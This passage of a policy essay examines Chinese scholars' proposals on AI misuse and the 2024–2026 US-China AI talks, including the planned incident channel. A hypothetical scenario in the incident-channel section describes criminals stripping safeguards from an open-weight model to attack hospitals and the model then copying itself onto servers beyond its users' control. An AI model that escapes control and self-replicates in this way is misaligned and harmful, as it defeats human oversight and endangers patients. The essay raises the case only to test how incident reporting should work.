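Xiao argues that a model's abilities should determine whether a company releases it openly, because both open and closed models carry risks. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, while closed models concentrate power in a few companies and can still be misused. Under her proposal, a company could openly release a model with general reasoning or programming skills, but would restrict one with proven skill in advanced deception or weapons of mass destruction. Companies would test for misuse with outside specialists, and could delay publishing a model's weights until safety research had caught up.

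Xiao's approach is more practical than Su and Jia's article and more cautious than Fu Ying's defence of openness in Paris, although Fu founded Xiao's centre. Xiao doesn't say who would make the final decision, and a company that profits from releasing a model has a reason to test it leniently.

In the collection's most surprising proposal, Sun, a CISS scholar, calls for multilateral export controls on highly capable models and key equipment. He accepts that access to AI should be controlled but objects to who controls it now and why. He thinks today's controls mainly serve the competition for technology, though he concedes that they make it somewhat harder for unidentified users to get powerful models. His example is the American rule of January 2025 that Qi and Su and Jia both criticise. He also suggests borrowing from an American programme that vets foreign buyers, so that cloud companies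 would check who was training large models on their machines.

Lu wants a binding agreement modelled partly on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The agreement would set minimum standards for security reviews of open models and include a fund to help countries comply. The comparison has some merit, since only a few companies build the most capable models, just as a few made most of those chemicals. But manufacturers could replace the chemicals with safer ones, whereas defenders need the same skill that lets a model attack a network.

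Li describes what China already does at home through government supervision, company responsibility, industry self-regulation and public reporting. China has no single AI law, so officials use rules on data, biosecurity, cybersecurity and online content. By June 2025 there were 57 national and industry standards on AI safety governance. The following month, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their safety practices. Li gives no evidence that any of this has stopped a terrorist or a gang. Many of his examples concern false information and the labelling of AI-generated content, which are easier to police than a model running on a criminal's own computer.

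The last two essays are about cooperation with the United States. Qi wants this cooperation to deal with specific problems, advance in small steps and leave room for economic development. The two countries could start by adopting similar filters for dangerous chemical and biological answers, each on its own models. This proposal doesn't fit his grid very well. Under the grid, states race when a severe risk is hard to identify, and he says attacks by non-state groups are hard to trace and may come from unexpected combinations of causes. A common enemy might be enough to make states cooperate anyway, but the grid doesn't include that factor.

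Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, draws lessons for AI from nuclear non-proliferation, although the two are a poor fit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts states, but he argues that the wider system also kept bombs from terrorists. Governments controlled the materials and took responsibility for laboratories and companies on their territory, and the nuclear powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng accepts that controlling materials won't work for AI, so he would focus on preventing the most dangerous uses.

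He also thinks misuse is a good subject for talks because neither country would have to limit the other's AI development. That may be too optimistic. If the main danger is that criminals can download powerful models, the obvious remedy is to publish fewer of them, which would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. The two governments could therefore agree completely about terrorists and still disagree about Chinese models such as Qwen and Kimi. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

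### From Geneva to Washington

Zheng ended by urging the two governments to use improved relations in 2026 to restart their official talks on AI, which they did within months.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | First intergovernmental talks on AI, with no second round |
| November 2024 | Xi and Biden in Lima | Statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
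| October 2025 | Xi and Trump in Busan | General promise to cooperate on AI |
| May 2026 | Xi and Trump in Beijing | Agreement to open an AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trade teams in New York | First AI session within the trade consultations |
| September 2026 | Xi and Trump in Washington | Dialogue established, incident channel agreed, next exchange due in November |
| November 2026 | Xi and Trump in Shenzhen | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent |

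In Geneva, American officials complained about misuse of AI by China itself, and the Chinese delegation complained about American technology restrictions. Zheng says the process stalled without substantive progress because the two sides disagreed and the American government then changed. By contrast, in the June 2026 CISS report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun calls the Geneva meeting a cautious but meaningful step and treats the Lima statement as part of the same progress.

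Chinese experts called for new talks well before the Beijing summit. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of CASS asked the Chinese and US governments to revive their dialogue, and in Munich the next month, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Just before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

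China's announcement after the summit didn't say what the dialogue would cover. Bessent said the purpose was to keep powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. In 2024 the United States had accused China itself of misusing AI, so misuse by a third party was a much easier subject for Beijing to discuss.

Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and wanted narrow steps, including exchanges on safety testing, parallel exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong also wanted an agenda limited to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and loss of control. She warned that AI security should not become an excuse to treat civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as security issues.

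In the same collection of expert views, an essay from CICIR cited Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at hacking, as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. CICIR argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. Cai was more worried that a few technological powers would form a closed club, and Sun wrote in June that cooperation was not meant to create a "G2".

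The June report draws, by its own account, on 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue. In it, Sun proposes bringing Britain, France and Russia into the agreement on nuclear weapons and extending the principle to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and advises against rushing into detailed military talks. Xiao again asks for better communication about major AI incidents.

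Bessent had expected the official talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the summit, but they began about four months after it. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent then held what China's Commerce Ministry called the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, as CCTV News reported on 24 September. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. The officials now handling AI meet often and have their presidents' attention, but they are also bargaining over tariffs, so the AI dialogue could easily end if the trade talks break down.

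Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the presidents agreed to set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while China called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place "in November".

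Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said he and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement doesn't use that term. The difference could cause confusion, because safety researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A Chinese official warned of an "SI incident" might not know whether it involved a runaway superintelligence or a fault in an ordinary chatbot.

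### What happened in November

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether their governments also held the promised round of AI talks. Bessent had said on 10 November that the summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no separate AI session. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic be what developers must do before releasing a system. The article still described the next dialogue as due in November.

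Bessent said the presidents had agreed at the summit that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This is much broader than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from AsiaOne's report of a television interview with Bessent, whereas the White House published the Lima wording. According to Xinhua, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is a more general point.

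Bessent also described the agreement inconsistently. He first mentioned "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and finally said that no major military operation should begin without "a human being involved". The last version is weak, since a general's order to invade would satisfy it even if software then chose every target. Sun had suggested in June that unofficial experts should first work out which weapons a wider principle would cover.

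The summit didn't settle the wider dispute. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

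### One alert through the incident channel

Public statements about the incident channel don't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before the summit. China seems to want considerable detail. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators had run short of time in September and planned to discuss specifics in November. It says the two sides must first decide what counts as a "major risk" and a "serious loss of control", then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what to do about a country that doesn't report.

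A hypothetical case shows why these definitions matter. Suppose a criminal gang downloads a Chinese open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it on rented servers in Malaysia. The gang uses the model to break into hospital networks and lock patient records for ransom. An American cloud company then notices that the model has started copying itself to servers the gang never rented. By then, it has hit eleven hospitals in Ohio and three in Guangdong.

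The first problem is who has to send the alert. Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving "its models". This model is Chinese, so China would be responsible for the warning, but the Chinese developer doesn't know what the gang did with the model it downloaded. The American company has the evidence, but its government has no duty to report because the model isn't American. Unless "its models" includes any model that a country's companies built, host or find involved in an incident, each government could wait for the other to report.

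The officials must then decide whether the attack is serious enough for the channel. An attack on fourteen hospitals falls far short of a catastrophe as the American glossary defines it, so the channel would need a much lower threshold. It might cover any attack that disrupts emergency care or reaches both countries. But criminals attack hospitals fairly often without much help from AI, so the channel would also need a rule about how large a part AI must play.

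They might also argue about whether this is misuse or loss of control. In the American glossary, it is misuse while the gang can still direct the program and loss of control once it can't. Li's Chinese definition of loss of control is broader and could cover the attack from the start. The distinction matters to responders because arresting the gang would stop the attack only if the gang still controls it. Nobody is likely to know that on Saturday night, so it should be possible to report the cause as unknown in the first message.

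If the two sides agree to report within 24 hours, they also need to decide whether that period starts when the company notices the copying or when a government agency confirms it. Waiting for confirmation makes false alarms less likely, but a self-copying program could spread a long way by then. The governments could solve this by allowing a short "suspected" alert first and a "confirmed" one later.

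The message also has to be useful. Chinese engineers would want to know which flaw the program exploits so that they could protect their hospitals. American officials might hesitate to tell them, because Chinese intelligence could use the same flaw to get into American networks. The two sides could agree to share the addresses of infected servers and instructions for blocking the program, and decide separately whether to disclose the flaw.

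Finally, they must agree on what an alert means. If China warns that one of its models is attacking hospitals, members of Congress will probably quote the warning in the next debate about banning Chinese AI. Chinese officials who expect this will be tempted to say nothing. The rules should state that an alert isn't an admission of fault and that neither government may use it to justify sanctions. Yuyuan Tantian calls for constraints on countries that fail to report, but a country that fears punishment whether or not it reports will probably keep quiet.

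The phrase "incident involving its models" therefore needs a definition before "loss of control" does, because without one nobody knows whose job it is to call. Better definitions also won't help if one side shows displeasure by not answering. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Whether the unofficial talks made a difference

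The best evidence that the unofficial meetings influenced the official talks is how closely the official agenda follows theirs. By the autumn, Yuyuan Tantian was listing almost the same tasks for the governments as the experts had worked on in Munich, including defining loss of control and sorting AI risks by level. Misuse by non-state groups came up in the Munich meetings, then in the March essays, and then in Bessent's description of the talks in May. Xiao asked for a way to communicate about incidents before the Beijing summit, and the presidents agreed to one four months later.

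Participants make fairly modest claims for the meetings. In the June report, Xiao says they help reduce misunderstanding, and Sun says they sustain communication and build an expert consensus that can eventually support official talks. Most trade negotiators are unfamiliar with AI, and political scientists have a theory of how experts might influence governments in that position. Peter Haas argued in the early 1990s that governments facing an unfamiliar technical problem turn to an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share an understanding of the problem's causes and of what to do about it.

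But the similar agendas are weaker evidence than they look. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed a core participant in the unofficial dialogue for its article, so some of the overlap may come from that person. Governments could also have thought of these ideas on their own. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents, so an official who wanted an AI channel had an obvious model. By May, reports about Mythos would have given governments good reason to worry about hackers, whatever the experts in Munich were saying.

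The dialogue also involves a small circle of people. Five of the six contributors to the March collection worked on the Chinese glossaries or spoke for the dialogue, and two of the essays first appeared on the Brookings website. Their agreement with one another is weak evidence of what the Chinese military or the internet regulator thinks. An epistemic community like this may be much better at persuading its own members than at persuading officials such as He Lifeng.

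CISS does research commissioned by several ministries, including those responsible for foreign affairs, science and finance, according to a profile at the end of the March collection. This gives its scholars a way to get their ideas to officials, but officials can also use the connection to try out a position through scholars before adopting it. That makes the scholars' influence harder to prove. If Xiao recommends an incident channel and Beijing later proposes one, the idea could have started with either Xiao or officials.

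The gap in official talks is a partial test of the unofficial dialogue's influence. The experts kept meeting for more than two years after Geneva, but the governments didn't return until relations between their presidents had improved. This suggests that the dialogue can't restart official talks by itself. It may still have made them more productive once they resumed, by giving negotiators a list of problems and some draft definitions.

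Brookings is still trying to contribute, and scheduled a public discussion of the official dialogue and the incident channel for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Distinctive wording in the channel's rules would be a more convincing sign of influence. Any government might decide by itself to report "serious" incidents, but if the rules repeat an odd phrase from one of the glossaries, or distinguish controllability from governability as the American one does, the negotiators almost certainly consulted the experts' papers.
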